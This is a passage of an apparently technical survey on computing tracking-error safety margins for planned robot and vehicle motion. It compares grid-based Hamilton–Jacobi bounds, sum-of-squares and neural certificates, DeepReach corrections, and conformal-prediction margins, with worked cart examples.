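Chen and colleagues computed bounds for three simulated vehicles. One is a car whose tracking model has five variables: two for position, plus heading, speed and turn rate. The planned car has only a position and a heading, and it moves at a constant speed of 0.1 (the example has no units of length). The error function is the squared distance between the two cars, and its smallest worst-case value is about 0.004. The square root of that value is 0.063, close to the reported bound of approximately 0.065, so the bound is a radius. The planned car covers that distance in about two thirds of a second.

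The computation took about 23 hours. In the simulated drive, the disturbances were random within their limits, and the error stayed below 0.05, which is 77% of the bound.

The second vehicle is the ten-variable quadrotor, again following a point that moves at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis in a wind of up to 0.1 m/s. Chen and colleagues give an error bound of approximately 0.9 metres. This is a half-width, because they compare it with the error along each axis. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.9 metres even though the wind always blew in the most harmful way.

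The 0.9-metre figure doesn't fit the other reported numbers. The error function is again a square, so its worst-case value of 0.3 corresponds to 0.55 metres. This quadrotor may also tilt by 20 degrees, up from 10 in the 2017 version, with the other limits unchanged. A machine with more control authority cannot need a larger bound, so 0.9 metres is hard to reconcile with the earlier 0.81. The true half-width is probably nearer 0.55. An overestimate wastes space but doesn't reduce safety. At 0.9 metres, two obstacles must be 1.8 metres apart for a planned path to fit between them, instead of 1.1 metres apart at 0.55.

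Most of the quadrotor's margin comes from the delay in tilting. If the 2017 version could tilt instantly, the cart's formula $w^2/\alpha$ would apply, and the margin would be about 21 centimetres instead of 81.

The third example is an eight-variable quadrotor that moves only horizontally. Its planner chooses accelerations of up to 1 m/s² along each axis, so the planned velocity can no longer jump. The wind can reach 0.2 m/s. The values had not settled after 15 seconds, so Chen and colleagues used the growing bound described earlier. Its smallest half-width is 1.11 metres, and the error along the plotted axis stayed below 0.45 metres. The flight took 13.4 seconds with the growing bound and 14.6 with a constant one, because the planner looks only 1.6 seconds ahead and can use the smaller, early part of the growing bound.

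The goal in that flight was a circle with a radius of 1 metre. Guaranteeing arrival requires shrinking the circle by the 1.11-metre bound, which leaves nothing. The quadrotor did reach the goal, but there was no proof that it would.

### Why the grids become too large

A grid with $n$ points for each of $k$ variables has $n^k$ points. Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, solved two problems with 121 points per variable. The problem with two variables needed 14,641 points and 20 seconds, while the one with four needed 214 million points and 3 days. Both the number of points and the time rose by a factor of more than 10,000. This exponential growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*.

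The computations of Chen and colleagues used coarser grids:

| Computation | Variables on one grid | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-variable quadrotor, vertical axis | 2 | 10,201 | 15 seconds |
| Ten-variable quadrotor, horizontal axis | 4 | 6.3 million | 12 hours |
| Eight-variable quadrotor, horizontal axis | 4 | 27.7 million at each of 75 times | 30 hours |
| Car | 5 | 55 million | 23 hours |

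The car's computation used faster software than the ten-variable quadrotor's, so their running times are not directly comparable. The 75 tables for the growing bound hold about 2 billion numbers, or 17 gigabytes at eight bytes each, which matches the memory that Chen and colleagues report.

The split of the ten-variable quadrotor into one problem per axis works because no variable, control or wind component appears in more than one of them. If the error function is the largest of the three squared gaps, the worst case for the whole quadrotor is simply the largest of the worst cases for the three axes. The three separate grids have about 12.5 million points in total. A single grid with the same spacing would have

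$$6{,}255{,}001^2\times 10{,}201 \approx 4\times 10^{17}$$

points, and storing one number at each would take about 3 million terabytes.

The split also requires the planner's limits on each axis to be independent. A planner limited to 0.5 m/s in total, rather than along each axis, could not fly at full speed in two directions at once. The three separate computations would still allow for that motion, so their bound would be valid but larger than necessary. Many machines can't be split this way. Rubies-Royo and colleagues started with a six-variable quadrotor model that split into three pairs. When they added heading as a variable, the two horizontal axes became coupled, because the direction of a tilt then depended on the heading.

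A more accurate margin takes much longer to compute, for the same reason. Halving the grid spacing in all five of the car's variables multiplies the number of points by 32, and standard solvers then also need about twice as many time steps. The 23-hour computation would therefore take roughly two months. Bohn, Hess and Hohmann (2025), in *Captivity-Escape Games as a Means for Safety in Online Motion Generation*, say that a margin with decent accuracy takes days to compute even for simple models with few variables. They add that the grid method doesn't ensure the accuracy of its result, which they consider a safety risk.

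### A polynomial in place of a table

Singh and colleagues replace the table with a polynomial $V$ of the relative state and make the tracking controller a polynomial too. The bound is the region where $V\le 1$. $V$ must satisfy the boundary condition for certificates given earlier, which requires every error with $V=1$ to move inwards, whatever the planner commands.

The boundary has infinitely many points, and software cannot test them one at a time. Sum-of-squares programming deals with them all at once, which the cart can show in a few lines. Let $\delta$ be the wind minus the planned velocity, which lies between −0.6 and 0.6 m/s. The gap then changes at $\dot e = v+\delta$. Take the polynomial and controller

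$$V = 58.3\,e^2+45.8\,ev+11.1\,v^2,\qquad a=-13.7\,e-6.67\,v.$$

Differentiating $V$ and collecting terms gives

$$\dot V = -2.55\,V+7.07\,\delta^2-7.07\,(\delta-8.24\,e-3.24\,v)^2.$$

On the boundary, the first term is −2.55, the second is at most $7.07\times 0.36 = 2.55$, and the third is never positive because it is a square with a minus sign. $\dot V$ therefore cannot be positive there, whatever the planner and the wind do. Inside the region, the controller never needs more than the available 2 m/s².

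The region is an ellipse that extends 30 centimetres on each side of the plan, compared with 18 centimetres for the exact bound. The best controller switches abruptly from full acceleration in one direction to full acceleration in the other, which a linear controller cannot do, and the best region has corners, which an ellipse cannot reproduce.

For a real vehicle, a solver has to find the numbers. In general it looks for polynomials $L$ and $L_i$ such that

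$$-\dot V+L\,(V-1)+\sum_i L_i\,g_i \quad\text{is a sum of squares},$$

where the inequalities $g_i\le 0$ describe the planner's limits and each $L_i$ is itself a sum of squares. On the boundary $V-1$ vanishes and the terms $L_i g_i$ are at most zero, so $\dot V$ cannot be positive. Singh and colleagues ask for a strict decrease, which takes slightly more. In the cart example, $L$ is −2.55, the only $L_i$ is 7.07, and $g$ is $\delta^2-0.36$.

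A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $z^{\top}Qz$, where $z$ is a list of products of the variables and $Q$ is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Standard optimisation software can search for such a matrix. The condition multiplies the unknown controller by the unknown $V$, which makes it hard to solve for both at once. Singh and colleagues therefore improve one while holding the other fixed, and then swap. The search can stop at a bound that is not the smallest, or fail to find any.

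A polynomial takes far fewer numbers to store than a grid. A quadratic polynomial in eight variables has 45 coefficients, while a grid with 31 points per variable would have about 850 billion points. Higher-degree polynomials give tighter bounds, but the matrices soon grow large.

Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on a five-variable car that follows a simpler car. The polynomial method took 5 minutes and the grid method about 25 hours. The polynomial bound was looser. It was 1.7 times as large as the grid bound if the grid bound was 42% smaller, according to the text, or 2.4 times as large if the grid bound was 42% of the polynomial bound, according to the figure caption. The comparison aimed to make the whole set small, including its extent in heading and speed, rather than to minimise the position error alone.

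For a four-variable car following a point, the grid method gave a safety margin with a radius of 0.1 metres and the polynomial method gave 0.3. A change of coordinates reduces this problem to three variables, and the grid method took 5 minutes to the polynomial method's 2. Singh and colleagues recommend the grid method in such cases. Using the polynomial method instead would save three minutes but increase the smallest usable gap between two obstacles from 0.2 to 0.6 metres.

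The margin can differ greatly by direction. For a six-variable quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, with a planner that limits acceleration to 0.5 m/s², the polynomial bound is 36 centimetres horizontally but only 3 vertically. The horizontal bound is larger because the quadrotor has to tilt before it can move sideways, while its rotors push upwards directly. Computing the bound took 172 seconds.

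The hardest example is an eight-variable aircraft whose equations do not split into separate groups. The plan assumes a speed of 6.5 m/s and a turning radius of at least 30 metres. The bound extends 5.6 metres forwards and backwards, 3.8 metres to each side and 4.5 metres up and down, while the aircraft fits in a box 2 metres long and wide. Singh and colleagues call this size reasonable because the plan already uses the aircraft's normal cruising speed, which leaves it little spare speed to catch up. The computation took less than two hours.

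None of these polynomial bounds allows for wind, because the tracking models have no disturbance term. The solver also works with polynomial approximations of sines and cosines, which are valid only over a limited range. For the five-variable car, an extra condition keeps the heading error within 30 degrees. The certificate therefore applies to the approximated equations. The search also accepts a result that violates the conditions by less than a chosen small tolerance.

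Later work extends the same approach to errors in the model itself. Schweidel, Seiler and Arcak, in *Safe-by-Design Planner-Tracker Synthesis with Unmodeled Input Dynamics*, allow for an unknown component between the controller's command and the machine, as long as its effect on signals stays within a stated limit. Their example is a vehicle that avoids obstacles despite delayed inputs. It is useful for a proof to cover delay, since the cart needed 6 centimetres more margin for a delay of 0.1 seconds.

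### Neural certificates and the search for counterexamples

Li and colleagues, whose neural certificates need no polynomial equations, train an ellipsoid together with the controller and $V$, which they call a storage function. The ellipsoid has to contain the region $V\le 1$. The planner uses it as its margin because an ellipsoid is easier to handle than a region defined by a neural network. The training rewards a small ellipsoid, and it penalises every sample with $V\ge 1$ at which $V$ fails to decrease and every sample with $V\le 1$ that lies outside the ellipsoid.

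To find violations that the samples missed, the solver looks for counterexamples, meaning an error, a planner command and a disturbance that together satisfy

$$(V\ge 1\ \text{and}\ \dot V\ge 0)\quad\text{or}\quad(V\le 1\ \text{and}\ e^{\top}Ee>1),$$

where $e$ is the tracking error and $E$ is the matrix that defines the ellipsoid.

Li and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a four-variable car, a six-variable car model with tyre forces, and the ten-variable quadrotor with the limits from the 2017 FaSTrack example. The machines followed their plans closely, and the quadrotor avoided obstacles enlarged by the learned bound. The researchers plot the quadrotor's bounds but do not state their sizes or compare them with the 0.81 metres from the grid. On the six-variable car, they also measured how often fresh random samples violated the conditions, and report that the solver's counterexamples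 substantially reduced this rate. The lower rate is evidence of better training, but a certificate requires zero violations.

The margin is valid if the solver's limited search range includes the whole region $V\le 1$ and its boundary, because an error that starts inside the region then cannot leave it. Even then, recovery from a large error outside the range remains unproved. If the region extends beyond the range, part of its boundary is unchecked, so the margin is also uncertain.

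The solver's numerical tolerance could also hide a very small violation, but such solvers usually err towards false alarms, so this matters less than the limited range. After a set number of rounds, the printed algorithm returns the current networks even if the solver is still finding counterexamples, so a user has to check how the run ended.

### A worse controller needs a wider margin

Learned controllers are rarely optimal. This need not invalidate a margin. Let $J(\kappa,d)$ be the largest error that occurs when the machine uses controller $\kappa$ and the planner and wind together follow strategy $d$. The margin that $\kappa$ needs is the worst case over all strategies, and the best controller is the one that makes this as small as possible:

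$$\max_d J(\kappa,d)\ \ge\ \min_{\kappa'}\max_d J(\kappa',d).$$

A poor controller has a larger worst-case error, but enlarging obstacles by that amount still keeps the machine safe. The cart's linear controller, for example, has a worst-case error of 30 centimetres instead of 18.

For many vehicle models, the best control in the worst case is always at one of its limits, such as full tilt to the left or right. Rubies-Royo and colleagues use this fact to avoid large grids. For each control, they train a small neural network, called a classifier, to choose between the two limits. The number of classifiers therefore depends on the number of controls, not the number of state variables. Each classifier takes up about 10 kilobytes, compared with about 10 gigabytes for a dense four-variable grid. On the four-variable problem, training took 30 minutes, while the grid computation took 3 days. On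 the two-variable problem, the grid was faster, taking 20 seconds compared with 10 minutes for training.

The disturbance is harder to replace with a learned version than the controller is. A poorly trained controller makes the computed error larger, but a poorly trained disturbance makes it smaller, so the margin may be too small. Rubies-Royo and colleagues therefore claim a guarantee only if the worst disturbance strategy is known beforehand, for instance from a formula. Even then, the strategy that does the most harm to the best controller may not do the most harm to a learned one, which can have weaknesses of its own. Simulating the learned controller against that strategy gives an error at least as large as the optimal bound, but the controller is certain to stay within that error only if no other strategy produces a larger one.

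In a six-variable test, the grid and two classifiers gave similar bounds. One classifier was trained against the known worst disturbance and the other against a learned disturbance. Rubies-Royo and colleagues then flew a small quadrotor using a seven-variable model that was too large for a grid. The quadrotor stayed well within its bound, but the margin was not proven because they had learned the disturbance for that model. DeepReach, which trains a network to represent the value function, also needs a separate estimate of its error.

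### Where the conservatism comes from

A margin can exceed what a machine needs for four reasons. It allows for a planner that tries to get away from the machine, and for a disturbance that always acts in the worst way. The computation may find a bound that is larger than the smallest possible one. Finally, the software may enlarge obstacles by a box that surrounds the actual bound. The available numbers separate these causes only in part:

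| Comparison | Ratio of margins or errors | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cart in wind: any plan against constant velocity | 36 | Hostile planner |
| Cart with any plan: wind against still air | 1.4 | Worst disturbance |
| Cart: ellipse against exact bound | 1.7 | Loose approximation |
| Four-variable car: polynomial against grid | 3 | Loose approximation |
| Five-variable car: polynomial against grid | 1.7 or 2.4 | Loose approximation |
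| Five-variable car: grid bound against simulated error | at least 1.3 | Planner, disturbance and grid error together |
| Eight-variable quadrotor: grid bound against simulated error | at least 2.5 | Planner, disturbance and grid error together |

For full vehicle models, loose approximation is the only cause that has been measured separately, because both methods were applied to the same planner and model. The two comparisons with simulated errors mix several causes. Each also comes from a single flight or drive, and a longer test might produce larger errors and a lower ratio.

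The ten-variable quadrotor simulation could have shown how much of the margin is due to the planner, since it combined worst-case wind with an ordinary planner. Chen and colleagues plot the error but report only that it stayed below 0.9 metres. The four-variable car gives a better clue because its model has no wind. A car that had settled onto a straight plan at constant speed would have no error, so almost all of the 0.1-metre grid bound is an allowance for possible changes in the plan.

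The cart's margin grows with the square of the combined speed of planner and wind, so their separate contributions don't add up to the total. Removing the wind cuts the margin by 5.5 centimetres, from 18 to 12.5. If the planner's changes of velocity are removed first, only 0.5 centimetres remain, so removing the wind after that cuts the margin by just 0.5. Measuring the wind more precisely will therefore reduce the margin much more if the planner is free to make sharp turns.

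None of the tests measures how much space the box adds, but geometry gives a rough idea. A square drawn around a circular bound has 27% more area, and its corners are 41% further from the centre than the circle is. In three dimensions, a box around a sphere has 91% more volume. The box adds no space for the ten-variable quadrotor, because separate bounds on the three axes already form a box. It would add more for the aircraft, because the aircraft's bound is longer than it is wide, and a fixed square that contained it at every heading would cover 125 square metres instead of 67. Singh and colleagues avoid this by turning the ellipsoid with the planned aircraft when they check for collisions.

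### Choosing the margin before the planner

Designers usually choose the planner's limits by judgement and then compute the margin. If the margin is too wide for the building, they have to slow the planner down and repeat a computation that may take a day. Bohn and colleagues call this kind of tuning intractable. They instead fix the margin and compute how capable a planner it allows. In their version of the game, the planned point starts inside a region of the permitted size and tries to escape, while the machine tries to keep it in. The planner can be as fast as possible provided the machine can always prevent an escape.

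For the cart, a margin of 10 centimetres allows a combined speed of $\sqrt{0.10\times 2} = 0.45$ m/s. Subtracting the wind leaves 0.35 m/s for the planner, compared with 0.5 m/s at a margin of 18 centimetres and 0.22 m/s at 5 centimetres.

Bohn and colleagues report that their method was orders of magnitude faster than the grid in a numerical example. They consider it fast enough to adjust the planner while the machine is moving. It uses formulas or numerical integration, whose errors an engineer can bound. Their tracking model has no disturbance term, so an engineer would have to account for the wind separately. With this method, a robot could move quickly through an open hall and slow down for a doorway, instead of using one speed and one margin for the whole building.

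## Margins estimated from data

The margins so far have relied on known equations of motion and on value functions solved or checked throughout the relevant region. For many machines, one or the other is unavailable. Engineers may have to learn the tracking model from recorded motion, and that model will be wrong in places. A value function with ten or more variables may require a neural network too large to check exhaustively, although *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) derives formal error bounds for some learned reachable sets. Random tests can help with both problems, using simulations to find errors in the value function and runs of the real machine to find errors in the model.

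### Training a network on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state $s$ and a remaining time $\tau$ and outputs a value $V(s,\tau)$. As with safety filters, the value is a worst-case clearance, so a state is unsafe if its value is zero or less. If $g(s)$ is the present clearance, the exact value function satisfies

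$$\max\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau}-\max_u\min_d\nabla V\cdot f(s,u,d),\ \ V-g(s)\Big\}=0.$$

This is the equation from the FaSTrack proof with the signs reversed, because large values are now good. The left side is called the *residual*. Training computes the residual at random states and times by differentiating the network, then adjusts the network to bring the residual's average size towards zero. It needs no examples of correct values. The computation required depends on how complicated the value function is. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on problems with nine and ten variables.

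Jeong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach*, trained such a network to supply FaSTrack's tracking error bound. Its inputs are the car's four relative variables and the planner's two speed limits. After ten and a half hours of training, it gave a bound for any speed limit in its range, so the car can slow its planner near obstacles and use a smaller margin there. In the comparison they plotted, the network's bounds were larger than those from a grid, which is reassuring but does not prove that they are large enough everywhere.

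A small average residual does not limit the error at any particular state. Where the residual is positive, the learned value can exceed the true value, and the network may then classify an unsafe state as safe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepReach with the exact solution of a six-variable pursuit problem and found that DeepReach's value was too high at 53% of states.

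### Correcting the safe set by simulation

The learned value function also defines a controller, so simulating that controller from a supposedly safe state can show whether the state is safe. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses such simulations to correct DeepReach. Let $\delta$ be the highest learned value of any state from which the learned controller fails. Every state with a learned value above $\delta$ is then safe.

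Finding $\delta$ exactly would require a search over all states, so Lin and Bansal estimate it. They draw $N$ random states, simulate the controller from each, and set the threshold at the highest learned value among the failures. They then draw a new batch from the states above the threshold, and they stop when a batch contains no failures. If

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\Big),$$

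at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining set is unsafe, with confidence $1-\beta$. For a violation rate of 0.1% and $\beta=10^{-16}$, this gives

$$N = 2{,}000\times(36.84+1)=75{,}683.$$

The formula gives a larger batch than necessary. If more than 0.1% of the set were unsafe, a batch of $n$ states would pass with probability below $0.999^n$, which is about $10^{-16}$ for 36,823 states. Repeating the test until a batch passes increases the chance of a misleading pass, as with the filters that allow retries, but four rounds at $10^{-16}$ each make no practical difference.

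How much of the safe set the correction removes depends on how well the network has learned. For a three-variable car avoiding a circular obstacle, Lin and Bansal stopped one training run early, and the threshold rose to 37 centimetres of learned clearance, more than the obstacle's 25-centimetre radius. With full training, the correction removed none of the safe set. It removed 10% in a version where the car has to reach a target, and 26% in a nine-variable problem where three cars have to avoid each other.

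A few bad states can cause most of this loss, because one failure with a high learned value raises the threshold everywhere. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If $k$ of $N$ simulated states fail, the violation rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, where

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta.$$

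In one test with the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 states failed, or 0.020%. With $\beta=10^{-16}$, the formula gives a violation rate of at most 0.026%. Lowering the assurance from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the verified safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space. Retraining the network on simulated outcomes can increase the safe volume further. For a six-variable rocket that must land while avoiding no-go zones, the original network had no safe volume at the 99.99% level, and the retrained network had a safe volume of 0.19.

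These rates are averages over volume, but a machine visits some states more often than others. Failures can also cluster, as the undertrained network's did around one heading. If a planner spends its time in 1% of the safe volume, an overall violation rate of 0.1% would still allow up to 10% of the states there to be unsafe. The simulations also contain no wind, and both papers leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

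### Results with up to 40 variables

Givens and colleagues train the network to err on the safe side. Their loss function pushes the residual below zero by a chosen amount $\epsilon$, because a function whose residual is nowhere positive cannot exceed the true value function. They prove that the exact solution of the shifted problem is at most $\epsilon\tau$ below the true value. In most of their tests, $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\tau$ is at most 1, so the exact solution gives up at most 0.02 of clearance, compared with a collision radius of 0.25 in the two-aircraft problems.

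A trained network only approximates the solution, so the unsafe set is enlarged to allow for violations found by sampling the residual at 200,000 points. The table gives the resulting unsafe volume as a share of the state space.

| Problem | Exact | DeepReach, corrected | ConDR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables | 8.6% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables | 7.4% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
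| Three cars, 9 variables | unknown | 37.9% | 24.7% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | unknown | 12.4% | 7.1% |

On the six-variable problem, the correction excludes about 6% of the truly safe volume with DeepReach and about 2% with ConDR. Part of the difference arises because DeepReach's network, unlike ConDR's, can output a value above the present clearance, so its correction has to be twice as large for the same residual.

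This correction is weaker evidence than a simulation of the outcome. Its theorem requires a limit on the residual at every state, but the sample establishes that limit for only 99% of states. An error in the other 1% can spread, because the value at one state depends on the states that follow it. In simulations of the three cars starting from states not known to be safe, 15.5% of runs without a filter ended in a collision, compared with 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR.

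In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a system with up to 40 variables, one "publisher" and 39 "subscribers", and found that volume can be a misleading measure. The version of DeepReach from *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) scored best by volume, with only 0.25% of its supposedly safe states failing. But when Lee and colleagues compared its predicted boundary with the true one on 100 two-dimensional slices, it had the wrong number of curves on 72 and no boundary on 9. Their own method had the wrong number on 27 slices and always found a boundary, although 3.04% of its supposedly safe states failed. A slice takes up almost none of a 40-dimensional volume, so random samples hardly ever land near it, even though a machine might operate there for long periods.

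Raw sensor data make margins even harder to estimate. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a filter with more than 16,000 inputs, trained for simulated racing and then transferred to a physical radio-controlled car. Uniform samples cannot cover an input space this large, so a useful statistical test has to sample situations the car actually encounters.

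### A quantile of measured errors as the margin

*Conformal prediction* converts measured errors into a margin without requiring a model of how the errors arise. An engineer runs the machine $n$ times and records the largest gap between machine and plan in each run. To cover a new run with probability $1-\alpha$, the margin is the error with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

counted from the smallest and rounded up to a whole number.

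With 99 runs and 95% coverage, the rank is $100\times 0.95 = 95$, so the margin is the fifth-largest error. If the cart's five largest errors are 21, 16, 13, 11 and 10 centimetres, the margin is 10 centimetres. If the new run and the other 99 are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest of the 100, which has a probability of 5%.

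The 95% is an average over new runs and over the batches of calibration runs that the engineer might have collected, so the margin from any one batch may cover more or less than 95% of future runs. With 99 runs, by the binomial formula above, about 44% of batches produce a margin that covers less than 95% of future runs, and 2.5% produce one that covers less than 90%. An engineer who wants to be at least 95% confident that the margin from their batch covers at least 95% of future runs should use the second-largest error, here 16 centimetres.

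High coverage takes many runs. For 99% coverage, the margin is the largest of the 99 errors. For 99.9%, it would be the 100th-smallest error, which does not exist, so the engineer needs at least 999 runs.

In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) enlarge obstacles and shrink the goal by a conformal margin. They calibrated the margin on 100 random planning problems per system, each with five circular obstacles. One system is a simulated six-variable quadrotor with random disturbances, whose planner uses a learned model. At a prescribed coverage of 90%, every returned plan reached its goal safely, compared with about 55% when the same planner ignored the model's errors. The planner found a plan less often as the margin grew, though the success rate stayed high. Natraj and colleagues do not state the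 size of the margins.

The guarantee averages over planning problems, so plans in cluttered rooms could fail more often than those in open ones. It also counts problems for which the planner finds no plan. At 90% coverage, if the planner found plans for only half the problems, all the failures could be among those plans, so up to 20% of them could fail.

### How model error grows along a plan

A conformal margin for whole runs treats the machine as a black box. Another approach bounds the learned model's error at each state and works out how the errors build up. A *Lipschitz constant* $L$ limits how fast the error can change between states. If the error at a training state is $\varepsilon_0$, the error at a distance $\rho$ from that state is at most $\varepsilon_0+L\rho$.

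Suppose the cart's learned model is off by 0.1 m/s² at the training states, and $L$ is 0.5 in matching units. The error is then at most 0.15 m/s² at a distance of 0.1 from the data. Subtracting this error from the cart's acceleration limit of 2 m/s² raises the any-planner margin from 18 to 19.5 centimetres. At a distance of 0.8, the error can reach 0.5 m/s², which raises the margin to 24 centimetres. $L$ usually has to be estimated from data, and the steepest change seen in a sample may be less than the steepest one that exists. The guarantees are therefore usually probabilistic, as in Knuth, Chou and colleagues' paper on planning with learned dynamics.

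If nothing corrects the errors, they can grow quickly. Let each step add an error of 1 centimetre and multiply the existing error by $a$:

| Steps | $a=1.1$ | $a=1$ | $a=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 cm | 10 cm | 6.5 cm |
| 20 | 57 cm | 20 cm | 8.8 cm |
| 50 | 11.6 m | 50 cm | 9.9 cm |

The error levels off only in the contracting case, where $a$ is below 1, and in this example it does so at 10 centimetres. Researchers therefore train the model, the controller or a contraction metric to keep $a$ below 1. A network that represents the metric outputs the matrix $M(s)$ from the earlier section, and the error bound has the same form as before, with model error added to the disturbance. The cart's 4-centimetre contraction bound would rise to about 6 centimetres if the learned model's estimate of the cart's velocity could be off by 0.05 m/s, in addition to the effect of the wind. The contraction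 condition has to hold at every state, but training checks it only at sampled states.

Pouladi (2026), in *Stable Fiber-Koopman Residual Dynamics for Environment-Constrained Robust Control*, trains a vehicle model with a penalty that favours contraction. If $\bar d$ is the largest error added per step, the model error after $k$ steps is at most

$$c_1a^k\|e_0\|+\frac{c_2\,\bar d}{1-a},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that convert between ways of measuring distance. In simulations where the road surface and wind changed every three seconds, the typical tracking error was 12.0 centimetres, compared with 17.4 for the best competing method. The model error exceeded the long-run part of the bound 3% of the time, and 31% of the time without the contraction penalty. The 3% does not necessarily contradict the theorem, because the first term can be large just after a change. But $\bar d$ is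 an assumed limit, and a training penalty does not enforce contraction at every state.

Conformal prediction can also bound the error at each step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives two ways to combine these bounds over a plan. The simpler one adds up the failure probabilities. A total of 5% over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 calibration runs, compared with 19 for a single 5% bound. The other uses one bound for the whole time series, which is tighter. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) apply conformal bounds to a learned model's local errors within a robust model predictive controller. Natraj and colleagues point out that this guarantee applies to one given task, while their own is an average over tasks.

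Stronger feedback can compensate for a poor model, but it makes the thrust vary more. In *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026) learn the unknown forces on a quadrotor and choose the gentlest feedback that meets a given error bound. In their simplified model of hovering, a constant unexplained acceleration $r$ shifts the height by $r/h_1$, where $h_1$ is the strength of the position feedback. If $r$ is 0.5 m/s², $h_1$ must be at least 10 to keep the shift within 5 centimetres. Halving the model error halves the required feedback strength, so the thrust varies less.

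### What happens when the planner changes

Conformal margins depend on the planner in a way that FaSTrack's do not. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which applies conformal margins to plans from a learned generator, states that the calibration runs and the next query must be exchangeable under the same fixed procedure for generating queries. Retraining the planner changes that procedure.

Suppose the cart's planner never exceeded 0.25 m/s during calibration, although its limit is 0.5 m/s. A suitable controller then keeps every error within about 6 centimetres, so the conformal margin is no larger than that. Later, engineers retrain the planner, and it starts to use its full speed and to reverse when a route looks blocked. If the cart is moving at full speed when the planner reverses, the error reaches at least 12.5 centimetres, even in still air. If this happens once in every run, coverage falls from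 95% to zero, although the cart has not changed.

A smaller change to the planner does less damage. If the new planner behaves as before in 90% of its runs and arbitrarily in the rest, at least $0.9\times0.95 = 85.5\%$ of the runs stay within the margin. An engineer rarely knows in advance what share of runs will be unchanged, because the new behaviour may appear only in situations that nobody has tested.

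Even using the margin can change the runs, because the same planner takes different routes, perhaps with sharper turns, once the software enlarges the obstacles. Natraj and colleagues deal with this in their theory by scoring each calibration problem by the worst error over all plans that solve it according to the model. That score covers every planner, but nobody can execute all those plans. Their experiments used ten plans per problem, all from one random-tree planner, and a learned planner could produce plans unlike any of the ten.

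### Margins that adapt during operation

If conditions may change, the software can keep adjusting the margin as errors come in. *Adaptive conformal inference*, a method from 2021, does this with a simple feedback rule. One version changes the margin $q$ after every run:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(b_t-0.05),$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With $\eta=2$ centimetres, the margin rises by 1.9 centimetres after a breach and falls by 0.1 after a run without one. One breach therefore balances 19 good runs.

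Adding up the changes over $T$ runs gives

$$\text{share of breaches}=0.05+\frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the cart's errors never exceed 18 centimetres, the margin stays within a range of 20 centimetres, so after 1,000 runs the share of breaches is within one percentage point of 5%. This holds whatever the planner did and however often it changed, without assuming exchangeability.

This guarantee applies only to the long-run average. If the margin is 10 centimetres and a new planner suddenly causes errors of 18 centimetres in every run, five breaches occur before the margin is large enough, and any of them could be a collision. If the margin grows while the machine is close to a wall, the machine may also end up inside an enlarged obstacle with no valid plan, so the design still needs a fallback. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines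 adaptive updates with a learned Hamilton–Jacobi safety filter, and *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to plan among moving obstacles.

Jeong and colleagues' method also changes the margin during operation, but in response to nearby obstacles instead of past errors. It looks up a worst-case bound for the current speed limit, so changing the planner would not affect the method's guarantee if the network were exact.

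### Size and strength compared with worst-case bounds

For the cart, the different methods give these margins:

| Basis | Margin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 18 cm | Every run of any planner within its limits, if the model and the wind limit are right |
| 95th of 99 errors | 10 cm | 95% of runs like the calibration runs, on average over batches |
| 98th of 99 errors | 16 cm | At least 95% of such runs, with 96% confidence |
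| Largest of 99 errors | 21 cm | 99% of such runs, on average over batches |

The 10-centimetre margin lets the cart pass through gaps 20 centimetres wider than itself, instead of 36. But a cart that makes 20 runs a day would exceed the margin about once a day. Some of these breaches may happen far from any obstacle and cause no collision. A designer who can accept only one breach in a million runs would need at least 999,999 calibration runs, and would have to repeat them after every change of planner.

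Measured errors can also show that a worst-case bound is wrong. If the cart used the controller from the worst-case computation, no run should have produced an error above 18 centimetres. The run with a 21-centimetre error shows that some assumption failed, perhaps because the load was heavier or the wind stronger than assumed. A conformal margin accounts for such effects without identifying them, if they occur as often in use as in calibration.

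An engineer can combine the two approaches by estimating the disturbance from data and then computing a worst-case bound. Suppose that the strongest wind in each of 99 runs, ranked from the weakest, is 0.12 m/s at the 95th place. The cart's formula then gives

$$\frac{(0.5+0.12)^2}{2}=0.192\ \text{m}.$$

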